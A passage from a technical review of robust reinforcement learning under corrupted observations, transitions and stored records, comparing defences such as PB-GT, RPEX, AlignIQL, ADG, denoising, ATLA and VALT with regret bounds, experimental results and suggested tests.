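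NP-hardness also describes only the worst cases, and many individual problems are much easier. The polynomial-time results apply only to problems with a finite number of states, so they don't cover the robots in the stored-corruption experiments.

### Learning while the dynamics change

In planning, the agent already knows the possible transitions. When it has to learn them, researchers usually measure its success by regret, the total reward it loses over all episodes by not following the best policy from the start.

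Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, gave the first guarantee that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes when an attacker corrupts some of the transitions. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, improved the guarantee to roughly

regret ≤ √T + C,

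where T is the number of episodes and C is the total corruption. The formula leaves out logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the problem. Each episode adds to C according to the largest error that the altered rewards and transitions could cause in an expected Bellman target. The agent doesn't need to know C in advance. The algorithm runs several learners that assume different amounts of corruption and shifts between them according to their results.

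Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 per episode and plays a million episodes with C = 10,000. The regret bound is then about 11,000, or 1.1% of the maximum total reward. The earlier bound by Lykouris and colleagues, (1 + C)√T + C², exceeds the largest possible regret of one million once C passes about 620.

If an attack stops, the added term C stops growing, and the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. If the attack continues at a steady rate, C grows in proportion to T. For example, if an attack adds 1 to C in every tenth episode, the average loss can stay at about 10% no matter how long the agent trains.

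Wei and colleagues measure regret against the best policy for the uncorrupted environment. This benchmark suits a temporary disturbance but not a permanent change, such as a robot's worn joint, which would count as corruption in every later episode. If the agent instead treats the altered world as the new environment and starts learning afresh, the change no longer counts as corruption.

The guarantee is also weaker for agents that generalise between states. For tasks that a linear model can describe, Wei and colleagues' efficient algorithm has a bound of about √((1 + C)T), which is 100,000 in the example above, or 10% of the maximum reward. They also found a method that restores the √T + C bound, but it takes too much computation to be practical.

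Even if a learner sees the true state, its average regret cannot approach zero when an attacker can choose new transitions freely in every episode. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, 2023) gives an algorithm whose regret grows with how adversarial the transitions are. The same algorithm tolerates arbitrary changes in the losses, the counterpart of rewards, without a similar increase in regret. Among attacks that leave observations alone, those that change the dynamics are therefore especially difficult.

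### Practising in one world and acting in another

He, Liu and colleagues study an agent that can train only in the original environment but has to perform well after the dynamics change. Its observations are accurate, but its data may contain little information about the states that matter later. In ordinary learning, a state that the agent almost never reaches has little effect on its score, but the agent might reach that state all the time after the dynamics change.

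They measure this problem by comparing how often a policy visits a state under the worst-case dynamics and under the original ones. The largest such ratio, over all policies, states and steps, is the supremal visitation ratio, C_vr. If an agent reaches a patch of ice in one of every 1,000 practice episodes but in half of all episodes after the change, the ratio for that state is 500. The number of practice episodes their guarantee requires grows in proportion to C_vr, so if 500 is the largest ratio, the agent needs about 500 times as many episodes as it would if C_vr were 1.

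He, Liu and colleagues prove that efficient learning is possible if C_vr is at most polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps. Their result covers finite problems with independent uncertainty for each state and action, under three standard measures of how far the dynamics can shift. For the constrained version of the problem with one of these measures, the KL divergence, they also assume that no possible transition is extremely rare.

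Without a limit on C_vr, learning can become exponentially hard. For any algorithm, there is a problem with A actions in which regret over K episodes is at least proportional to 2^A · √K. With ten actions, the factor 2^A is 1,024. In one small simulated task, the non-robust agent's performance fell sharply as the dynamics shifted further, and every robust agent outperformed it once the shift exceeded 0.6 on that task's scale.

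An agent that keeps learning after the dynamics change has an advantage, because the new dynamics take it to states that have become important, where it can collect data. The claim that accurate observations allow recovery from a dynamics attack is therefore strongest when the agent learns online in the changed environment.

### Better values or a better decision rule

During training against observation attacks, a simulator or laboratory could give the learning algorithm the true states while the agent acts on false observations. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) tests how much such training helps. In its experiments, the agent chooses actions from attacked observations, but the Bellman targets use the true state and the true next state, so false records do not distort the learned values.

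They build on an existing defence, belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning, which gives the agent a memory in the form of a belief set. This set contains every state the agent could be in, given its observations and actions so far. In a corridor of numbered cells where readings can be wrong by one, a reading of 5 means the agent is in cell 4, 5 or 6. If it moves one cell right, it must be in 5, 6 or 7. If the next reading is 7, which is possible only in cells 6, 7 and 8, the agent must be in 6 or 7.

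The agent then applies a worst-case rule. It finds each action's lowest Q-value among the states in the belief set and takes the action whose lowest value is highest. If moving right is worth 8 in cell 6 but −10 in cell 7, and moving up is worth 5 in cell 6 and 4 in cell 7, the agent moves up because 4 is higher than −10.

The original method uses worst-case reasoning in its Bellman targets and when it chooses actions. To find out which of these provides the protection, Venkatesh and colleagues added a variant called PB-GT, which collects training data with the worst-case rule but learns with ordinary targets. At test time, PB-GT normally acts greedily, taking the action with the highest Q-value for the state it observes. They tested each set of learned values with both the worst-case and greedy rules.

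The main test used a 5 × 5 grid. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step, +10 for reaching the gold and −10 for hitting the bomb. The attacker can shift the agent's reported position by one cell, and an episode ends after 1,000 steps if the agent reaches neither the gold nor the bomb. For each of 500 random seeds, the agents started from the same 2,000 episodes of ordinary Q-learning, and the two modified methods then trained for another 500 episodes under attack.

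| Learned values | Rule at test time | No attack | Attackers trained against that rule | Worst of 22 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Greedy | 7.35 | −612 | −969 |
| Pessimistic | Worst-case | −687 | −435 | −744 |
| Pessimistic | Greedy | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| PB-GT | Greedy | 7.45 | −564 | −950 |
| PB-GT | Worst-case | −732 | −611 | −848 |

The last column gives each seed's lowest score across 21 trained attackers and the no-attack case. Switching from the greedy to the worst-case rule raised this score on 89.6% of seeds with the pessimistic values and on 76.4% with the PB-GT values. When both used the worst-case rule, the pessimistic values scored higher than the PB-GT values on 65.4% of seeds.

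The averages are less clear-cut. Switching to the worst-case rule added 232 points with the pessimistic values but only 102 with the PB-GT values. Under the worst-case rule, the pessimistic values added 104 points, about as much as the rule added with the PB-GT values. With greedy decisions, the pessimistic values did no better than ordinary ones, so they helped only in combination with the rule. Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that most of the protection came from the decision rule.

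The trained-attacker column is less suitable for comparing the rules because the attackers facing the worst-case rule could see the agent's belief set, which made them stronger. Against attackers without that information, the worst-case rule scored −159 with the pessimistic values and −352 with the PB-GT values.

With greedy decisions, PB-GT did about as well as ordinary Q-learning, despite its extra training under attack. The two tied on 75.2% of seeds in the worst-of-22 comparison. This is unsurprising, because PB-GT assigns its values to true states and uses ordinary targets. The attack influences which states the agent visits but not the values it has to learn, and even with perfect values for every cell, the agent would still not know which cell it is in.

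### What the worst-case rule costs

On the 5 × 5 grid with no attacker, the worst-case rule lowered the pessimistic agent's average score to −687, compared with 7.35 for ordinary Q-learning. The agent's values were mostly sound, since acting greedily on them gave a median score of 7.09. But the agent did not know that its observations were true, and its belief set still held an average of 3.6 possible cells. It was so cautious about the bomb that about 70% of its episodes ran to the 1,000-step limit.

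On 268 of the 500 seeds, the pessimistic agent had its worst result with no attack. The grid experiment is therefore better evidence about which component matters than about whether the defence is worth using. Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that a one-cell error is too large for such a small map, but they did not test a larger map.

In a continuous version of the grid with smaller errors, the defence worked much better. Against an attack matched to each agent, ordinary Q-learning scored −20.8 and the pessimistic agent scored 2.0. Without an attack, the scores were 4.1 and 3.7. Swapping the decision rule on five seeds again suggested that the improvement came from the rule. The worst-case rule raised the score from −15.4 to 0.8 with the pessimistic values, and from −17.0 to 1.9 with the PB-GT values.

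Memory was essential there. Another agent considered every position within the error limit of the current reading but ignored earlier readings. It scored −0.6 without an attack and −26.0 under the matched attack, which was worse than ordinary Q-learning.

The cart-pole results most clearly separate the effects of learning from those of decision-making. Venkatesh and colleagues took a network trained without attacks, left its weights unchanged, and gave it the belief set and worst-case rule. It scored 500, the maximum, both with random noise and against an attacker who searched for harmful observations. With greedy decisions, the same network scored 291 and 300, respectively. After PB-GT's extra training under attack, the scores were lower still, at 131 and 134, although the results varied widely across only five seeds.

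The protection has limits. In a smaller cart-pole test with two seeds and faulty pole readings, doubling the maximum error cut the agent's worst average score from 500 to 140. The worst-case rule also took about 34 times as long per decision on cart-pole. More importantly, the belief set requires a limit on the observation error and a model of the dynamics, and the researchers supplied the true model for cart-pole and the continuous grid. If the dynamics also changed, the agent could rule out its true state.

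### Narrow bridges, dead ends and harmless noise

More training cannot overcome some attacks, whether they target the observations or the dynamics. On the narrow bridge described by Schott and colleagues, fully corrupting either one makes crossing virtually impossible, even with unlimited training. The agent can learn to take another route, if there is one, and lose only a little reward. If the bridge is the only way to the goal, training can succeed only when the attack is weak enough to leave some way across.

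They therefore propose "reward-preserving" attacks, which adjust their strength to the situation. For every state and action, an agent that has adapted to the attack must still be able to achieve

worst-case value + α · (normal value − worst-case value).

If an action is normally worth 100 but only 20 under the strongest attack, then with α = 0.6 the attack must leave the agent able to earn at least 68. The attacker can add strong noise where mistakes are easy to correct but must use weaker noise on the bridge.

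Schott and colleagues tested the idea with observation attacks on HalfCheetah. They took a trained agent and continued its training under attack for 30 million steps, with three seeds per setting. Agents trained at a fixed attack strength were robust mainly at that strength. The agent trained with α = 0.6 earned more than the fixed- and random-strength alternatives at every attack strength they tested, and it also scored higher without an attack.

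More learning can thus help against live observation attacks. The PB-GT results differ because PB-GT learned values for true states and then applied them to false observations. The HalfCheetah agent trained its policy directly on the false observations, so it could learn which responses work across several states that look alike. Mistakes also do less harm in HalfCheetah because they don't end the episode.

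For dynamics attacks, Schott and colleagues provide theory and a small grid example but no experiments with neural networks, so their work cannot show which type of attack is easier to recover from. In the grid, an agent that planned for the worst possible transitions everywhere became so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal. With a reward-preserving limit of α = 0.3, the agent reached the goal while still allowing for some uncertainty.

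A change in dynamics can also make recovery impossible, even for an agent with perfect observations. If a landslide blocks the only road to its destination, the agent will learn from accurate data that it can't get there. It may follow the best policy available under the new dynamics and still never return to its earlier score.

The regret guarantees for corrupted transitions don't cover irreversible errors. They assume that the agent starts again after each episode, so it can learn from a fatal mistake and do better next time. A real robot that breaks a leg on unexpectedly slippery ground may not get a second attempt.

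Observation noise is sometimes harmless. On the continuous grid, ordinary Q-learning scored about the same with random noise (4.3) as without it (4.1). Even a standard attack that changed the agent's preferred action in 28% of the states it visited left the score at 4.1. Only the attack matched to the agent's decision rule lowered the score, to −20.8. All three disturbances could distort readings by the same maximum amount, so the damage depended on whether the false readings led to harmful actions.

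## Choosing defences and testing whether they work

A defence that suits one kind of corruption can be useless or harmful against another. He et al. change RPEX's settings to fit the attack. They use one imitation rule for false observations and another for all other corruption, and they update the agent four times as often when the recorded actions are false. They can do this because they know which entry they corrupted, but someone with a failing training run has to identify the corrupted entry first.

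### Finding the cause

The tests below are proposed here, based on the mechanisms in the earlier sections, and are not an established procedure. They require the true states, from a simulator or a second sensor, for at least part of the run. Each comparison should start from copies of the same saved agent and use several random seeds.

The first step is to separate acting from learning. One copy of the agent acts on true observations but learns from corrupted records. A second copy acts on corrupted observations, which still misguide its actions, but learns from records that pair those actions with the true states.

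The next step is to repair one entry at a time, training one copy on records with only s restored and another on records with only s' restored. IQL allows a finer test because s enters all three losses. Using the true s in the policy loss and the false s in the V and Q losses, and then the reverse, would show whether imitation or value learning causes more of the damage.

Then test each policy twice, once with its preferred action in every state and once with actions sampled from its whole distribution.

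It helps to track the kurtosis of the Bellman targets, the kurtosis of the policy within single states, and the data support for the chosen actions during all these runs and a clean run of the same task. To measure support, one can compare each chosen action with the actions in the nearest trusted records, using the true state, because records filed under the wrong state would make bad actions look well supported.

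| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Only the copy with corrupted records declines | Stored corruption | Repair the records or learn from them more robustly |
| Only the copy with corrupted observations declines | Live observation fault | Memory, denoising or training under attack |
| Both copies decline | A faulty sensor whose readings also enter the buffer | Protect both the policy's input and the records |
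| Restoring s helps most | Actions and values stored under the wrong states | Repair s, or use AlignIQL |
| Restoring s' helps most | False Bellman targets | Repair s', or use a Huber loss and quantile estimates |
| Sampled actions do badly but preferred actions do well | Unwanted randomness in the policy | RPEX's penalty on rare, poor actions |
| Preferred actions also do badly | Errors in imitation or in the values | Compare the losses separately, as above |
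| Only the kurtosis of the Bellman targets rises | Extreme targets, probably from false next states | Huber loss |
| Only the kurtosis of the policy rises | Overweighted rare actions | Limit the imitation weights, or use RPEX's penalty |
| Support for the chosen actions falls | Out-of-distribution actions | Keep the old policy available |

With a faulty sensor, restoring either entry alone will give only part of the benefit. If restoring both makes no difference, the damage may already be in the network's weights, and the agent should restart from a copy saved before the trouble began. If the dynamics really changed, the old records may be hindering the agent's learning.

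### Normalisation and the number of updates

In tests on Hopper, He and colleagues found that state normalisation, which rescales states by their mean and standard deviation, significantly improved online learning under action and dynamics corruption. Normalisation doesn't correct any record, and the tests did not include observation corruption.

The number of updates per step is harder to set. Extra updates help mainly under action corruption, so RPEX makes four updates per step for that kind of corruption and one for the others.

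He and colleagues also tried four updates for the value functions and one for the policy on Walker2d. Under dynamics corruption, the score barely changed, from 92.2 to 92.6, but the standard deviation rose from 1.4 to 10.0. Under action corruption, the score was 96.7, compared with 118.9 in the main experiment. They label the 118.9 as a result with one update per step, but their list of settings gives four for that experiment, so we can't tell from this comparison whether extra policy updates help or extra value updates hurt.

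### Why AlignIQL can help with false observations

IQL learns V without specifying which policy would earn that value. AlignIQL looks for a policy that stays close to the recorded actions and whose actions have an average Q equal to V. Turning the requirement on Q into a penalty gives AlignIQL's imitation weight, exp(−η(Q − V)²), where η sets the strength of the penalty.

A small example shows why this could help. Suppose state A's own action is worth 1, and 10% of the records labelled A contain an action taken in state B, where it earned 2. With τ = 0.7, V(A) settles at about 1.21. The table shows how often each rule would choose each action in A when β and η are both 3.

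| Action | Share of the records | Usual rule | AlignIQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's own action | 90% | 31% | 98% |
| B's misfiled action | 10% | 69% | 2% |

The usual rule makes the misfiled action the most common choice, while AlignIQL almost removes it. But if the data were clean and the rare action really were better, the numbers would be the same and AlignIQL would discard an improvement. That may be why AlignIQL helped only under observation corruption in He and colleagues' experiments.

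AlignIQL also cannot help if A and B are equally valuable, since both rules then choose the misfiled action 10% of the time.

### How RPEX chooses between two policies

Policy expansion (PEX) addresses a problem that also occurs with clean data, since further training can destroy useful behaviour that the agent learned offline. RPEX follows the same steps as the original method in *Policy Expansion for Bridging Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*:

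1. Train a policy and value functions on the old dataset, then freeze the policy.
2. Create a new policy with its own parameters, and keep the value functions.
3. In each state, draw one action from each policy.
4. Give each action a weight, and choose between them in proportion to the weights.
5. Store the outcome, then train the new policy and the value functions on a mixture of old and new records.

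In ordinary PEX, the weight of an action is exp(Q/α), where α controls how strongly the choice favours the higher value. RPEX adds a term:

weight of aᵢ = exp(Q(s, aᵢ)/α) + κ · clip((Q(s, aᵢ) − V(s)) / πᵢ(aᵢ | s), −10,000, 100).

Here πᵢ(aᵢ | s) is the probability density that policy i gives to the action it proposed, and κ sets the size of the added term. The clip keeps the fraction between −10,000 and 100. This is the inverse probability weighting from the maze experiment. If a policy proposes an action that it rarely takes and that has a negative advantage, the fraction is a large negative number and the weight falls.

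Suppose 1/α = 3, κ = 0.1 and V = 0.9, and the two proposed actions have Q-values of 1.0 and 0.8. Without the added term, the weights are exp(3) ≈ 20.1 and exp(2.4) ≈ 11.0, so the agent chooses the better action about 65% of the time and the worse one 35%. The table shows what happens to the worse action as its density falls while the better action's density stays at 1.

| Density of the worse action | Chance of choosing it, added term outside the exponential | Chance of choosing it, added term inside |
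|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.4% | 35.0% |
| 0.1 | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| 0.01 | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| 0.002 | 23.1% | 0.4% |
| 0.001 | 4.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.0005 | −81% | Almost 0 |

The middle column uses the formula as He and colleagues print it. Below a density of about 0.0009, the worse action's weight is negative, so the formula no longer gives a valid probability. Below about 0.0003, the sum of the two weights is also negative, and the worse action's "probability" is above 100%. In that range, a program that limited the results to between 0 and 1 would always choose the worse action.

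The right-hand column uses the formula derived in their appendix. The derivation starts from an objective that rewards high value and varied choices and penalises rare, poor actions. The solution is exp(Q/α + κ(Q − V)/π), but the next line of the appendix moves the κ term outside the exponential, where it also appears in He and colleagues' slides.

With the term inside the exponential, weights are always positive and the penalty takes effect at much higher densities. But the upper limit of 100 then offers little protection, because the weight of a rare action with a positive advantage can be multiplied by up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, whereas the printed formula adds at most 10. Anyone who reuses RPEX should check which of the two versions the code computes and how it handles negative weights.

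Densities also depend on how many numbers make up an action and how widely the policy spreads them. If each of the six numbers in a Walker2d action follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, a typical draw has a density of roughly 0.01. With a standard deviation of 1, the density falls to roughly 0.0002, which is low enough to make the weight negative in the example. The same κ can therefore have a mild effect on one robot and a severe effect on another, although He and colleagues found that RPEX was fairly insensitive to κ on Hopper.

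### What RPEX's penalty can and cannot do

Most of RPEX's benefit comes from the penalty on poor actions. He and colleagues changed the clipping limits on Walker2d under dynamics corruption. With the usual limits, RPEX scored 92.2. With limits of 0 and 100, which remove the penalty and keep only the bonus for good actions, the score fell to 62.1 and varied widely between runs. RIQL-PEX, which has neither the penalty nor the bonus, scored 89.5, so the bonus alone appears to hurt performance.

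RPEX's penalty depends on the sign of the estimated advantage. He and colleagues acknowledge that inaccurate values can give a promising action a negative advantage, in which case RPEX penalises it. False observations can cause the opposite error. If successes from state B make B's action look good in state A, its estimated advantage in A is positive and RPEX gives it a small bonus. The penalty may therefore help less under observation corruption, which could be why RPEX also needs AlignIQL there.

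RPEX took about 14% more training time than RIQL-PEX on Hopper and 66% more than plain RIQL, mostly because of the second policy. It also needs exact action probabilities, which some policies, such as diffusion policies, do not readily provide.

### Repairing the records before learning

Robust learning leaves the false records in place. Correcting them first would remove the problem at its source, and sometimes this is easy.

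In He and colleagues' observation attack, the true value of a false state s is still in the buffer, as the next state s' of the previous record. A defender who keeps the records in order can copy it back, except at the start of an episode. The defender can likewise replace a false s' with the s of the next record. If both kinds of corruption may be present, the defender can tell from a mismatch between neighbouring records that one value is wrong, but not which one.

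A faulty sensor leaves no correct copy. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ADG*, study this harder case. They corrupt the states in whole trajectories before splitting them into records. Their method repairs the states with a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise. Such a model normally needs clean examples, but ADG has only the corrupted dataset, so it works in three stages:

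1. Add extra noise to every sequence, so that clean and corrupted states become hard to tell apart, and train a model on all of them to predict the noise.
2. Use this model to estimate the noise in each original state, and mark the states with high estimates as corrupt.
3. Train an ordinary diffusion model on the states that seem clean, and use it to correct the marked ones.

Adding more noise hides the original corruption better but also erases more useful information. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, the signal that reveals a corrupt state grows with the square of the error, so halving the error leaves a quarter of the signal. A constant error, such as one from a badly calibrated sensor, could escape detection altogether because ADG has no outside information to compare the readings with.

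Liu and colleagues tested five offline algorithms, including IQL and RIQL, on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, using either the full datasets or a tenth of the data. Deleting all the corrupt states did not fully restore performance, particularly with the smaller datasets. Repairing the corrupt states with ADG brought scores close to those on clean data. Repair did about as well as this perfect deletion for algorithms that learn from single transitions, but much better for those that learn from sequences, because deletion leaves gaps that they cannot handle.

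The Robust Decision Transformer, one of the sequence-based algorithms, randomly drops parts of its internal input during training and gives less weight to doubtful records. As it learns, it gradually corrects the actions and rewards in its data but not the states, which Liu and colleagues note are harder to recover because they contain so many numbers. The method can therefore tolerate false observations but, like Zhang and Yang's TRACER, does not repair them.

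The tests of ADG and the Robust Decision Transformer used fixed datasets, and these methods are harder to apply to an agent that keeps learning. ADG repairs a state using the states before and after it. An online agent could wait a few steps for the later states before storing a record, but it must choose each action before they arrive. As its behaviour changes, the agent will also reach unfamiliar states, which a repair model might mistake for noise and alter.

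### Cleaning observations before the agent acts

During a live observation attack, the policy needs a better input when it chooses an action, so repairing the buffer is not enough. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) adds two networks in front of a trained policy and leaves the policy unchanged.

The detector learns to reproduce normal sequences of observations. If its output differs from the latest observation by more than a set threshold in any variable, it flags the observation as an anomaly. The denoiser then estimates the true observation from the recent history. To train the denoiser, the researchers applied two kinds of attack to stored normal observations, so the robot didn't have to act under attack during training.

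This restored much of the lost performance. Under an attacker trained to minimise reward, one Hopper policy's reward rose from 267 to 2,814. Without an attack, the defended agents kept 91% to 100% of their reward across ten combinations of robot and policy.

Xiong and colleagues also compared their defence with ATLA, a method that trains agents under attack. They used each agent's worst score across four attacks, and denoising scored higher than ATLA in 5 of 10 comparisons. Four of those five involved policies trained with the TD3 algorithm, whereas ATLA uses PPO. Among the PPO policies, denoising scored higher only on Hopper. On Ant, a four-legged robot, its worst score was 1,042, compared with ATLA's 3,765.

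A denoiser could also cause trouble if the dynamics change. It might treat true observations of the altered environment as anomalies and replace them with what was normal before the change. The dynamics attack would then corrupt the agent's observations too. Xiong and colleagues did not test this, but anyone who combines denoising with online learning should.

### Training against a learned adversary

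Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* to prepare agents for the strongest attacks the team could find. They first hold the agent fixed and train an adversary by reinforcement learning, with the agent's losses as its reward. They then hold the adversary fixed, train the agent against it, and repeat both steps.

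The best version of ATLA also gives the agent a memory and penalises it for reacting very differently to similar observations. On Ant, an ordinary agent scored 5,687 without an attack and −872 under the worst of six kinds of attack, while this version of ATLA scored 5,359 and 3,765. Memory alone was not enough, since an agent with memory but no training under attack scored −513.

Zhang and colleagues also tried training the agent's policy and advantage estimates on true states instead of the attacked observations, but this worked worse. That result fits those from PB-GT, where the agent could not use accurate values for true states to work out how to act on false observations.

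The main drawback of training an adversary is that it needs its own interactions with the environment. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a method called VALT. The adversary gains exactly what the agent loses, so VALT can use the agent's own Q-function to identify the most harmful false observation. One version, VALT-EPS, searches for that observation directly and mixes it with random noise. Another, VALT-SOFT, trains a network to produce harmful observations. Both build on SAC, an algorithm that reuses old experience from a replay buffer.

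The table gives each agent's average reward without an attack, then its lowest average across all the attacks. Robust-SAC adds only the penalty for reacting differently to similar observations.

| Task | Ordinary SAC | Robust-SAC | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT | ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10,985 / −51 | 6,350 / 2,026 | 6,027 / 4,647 | 5,881 / 3,584 | 5,082 / 3,504 |
| Hopper | 3,199 / 2,979 | 3,237 / 2,947 | 3,297 / 3,212 | 3,228 / 2,986 | 3,484 / 1,806 |
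| Walker2d | 5,866 / 337 | 5,840 / 5,180 | 5,901 / 3,442 | 5,604 / 4,981 | 3,948 / 2,359 |
| Ant | 6,583 / −1,953 | 6,790 / 68 | 6,332 / 1,487 | 6,719 / 2,757 | 5,433 / 2,408 |

VALT needed 0.5 to 3 million steps, depending on the task, while ATLA needed 10 to 20 million. Part of that difference comes from SAC, so a fairer comparison is with an SAC agent trained against a separate adversary. That training took another 5 to 10 million steps and usually produced a less robust agent than VALT did.

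No version of VALT was best everywhere. On Walker2d, the simpler Robust-SAC had the highest worst-case score. On Ant, training VALT-SOFT entirely on attacked observations made the agent so pessimistic that learning broke down. Nakanishi and colleagues found that an equal mixture of clean and attacked observations generally worked well. The search in VALT-EPS requires a lot of computation, so they used random noise instead while collecting data.

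These experiments measure how well finished policies withstand an attack, not whether an agent that is already failing could recover by switching to this kind of training.

### How to check a defence

The first check is performance without an attack. On HalfCheetah, VALT-EPS earned 45% less reward than ordinary SAC in this test. Even if every attack were the worst one in the table, ordinary SAC would earn more on average unless attacks affected more than about 51% of episodes. Protecting against rare attacks can therefore lower average reward considerably, but average reward is a poor guide if a single failure could injure someone.

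Testing an agent only against weak attacks can make it look much safer than it is. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, an ordinary PPO agent on HalfCheetah earned a reward of 7,117 without an attack and 5,486 with random noise, a loss of 23%. The strongest earlier attack reduced the reward to 489, and a learned adversary reduced it to −660. All of these attacks had the same limit on how much they could change the agent's observations.

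Tests should also include attackers who know about the defence. When Xiong and colleagues let attackers target the detector, denoiser and policy together, the largest drop in reward was 28%, but some rewards rose, in one case by 63%. An attacker who knows about a defence can still use the original attack, so a properly optimised attack should never do less damage than the original. The rises suggest that the attackers didn't find the worst case and that 28% may be too low.

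For stored corruption, He and colleagues tested RPEX online against adversarial next states but not adversarial observations. An attacker who knew how RPEX works could try to pair successful actions with states where those actions are harmful. This would raise the actions' estimated advantage and avoid the penalty.

A defence also needs tests at several corruption levels, with the rate and scale varied separately. He and colleagues repeated their Walker2d test of fewer but larger errors, this time corrupting actions. RPEX's average score fell from 118.9 to 97.0, with a reported standard deviation of 105.3. Unless that figure is a misprint, the runs varied too much for the average to be very informative. The rate and scale also changed together, so we can't tell from this test which one mattered.

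Finally, the test should continue after the attack stops, long enough for clean records to replace the corrupted ones. In He and colleagues' set-up, this would never fully happen, because half of each batch comes from the old dataset, where 30% of records are corrupt. About 15% of each batch would stay corrupt however long the agent trained.

For a live defence, the same phase tests whether the agent returns to normal behaviour. Xiong and colleagues' least accurate detector was right 95% of the time when there was no attack, which means about 50 false alarms in 1,000 steps. An agent that learned to be cautious under attack may remain cautious on true observations, as the worst-case rule did in the grid experiment.
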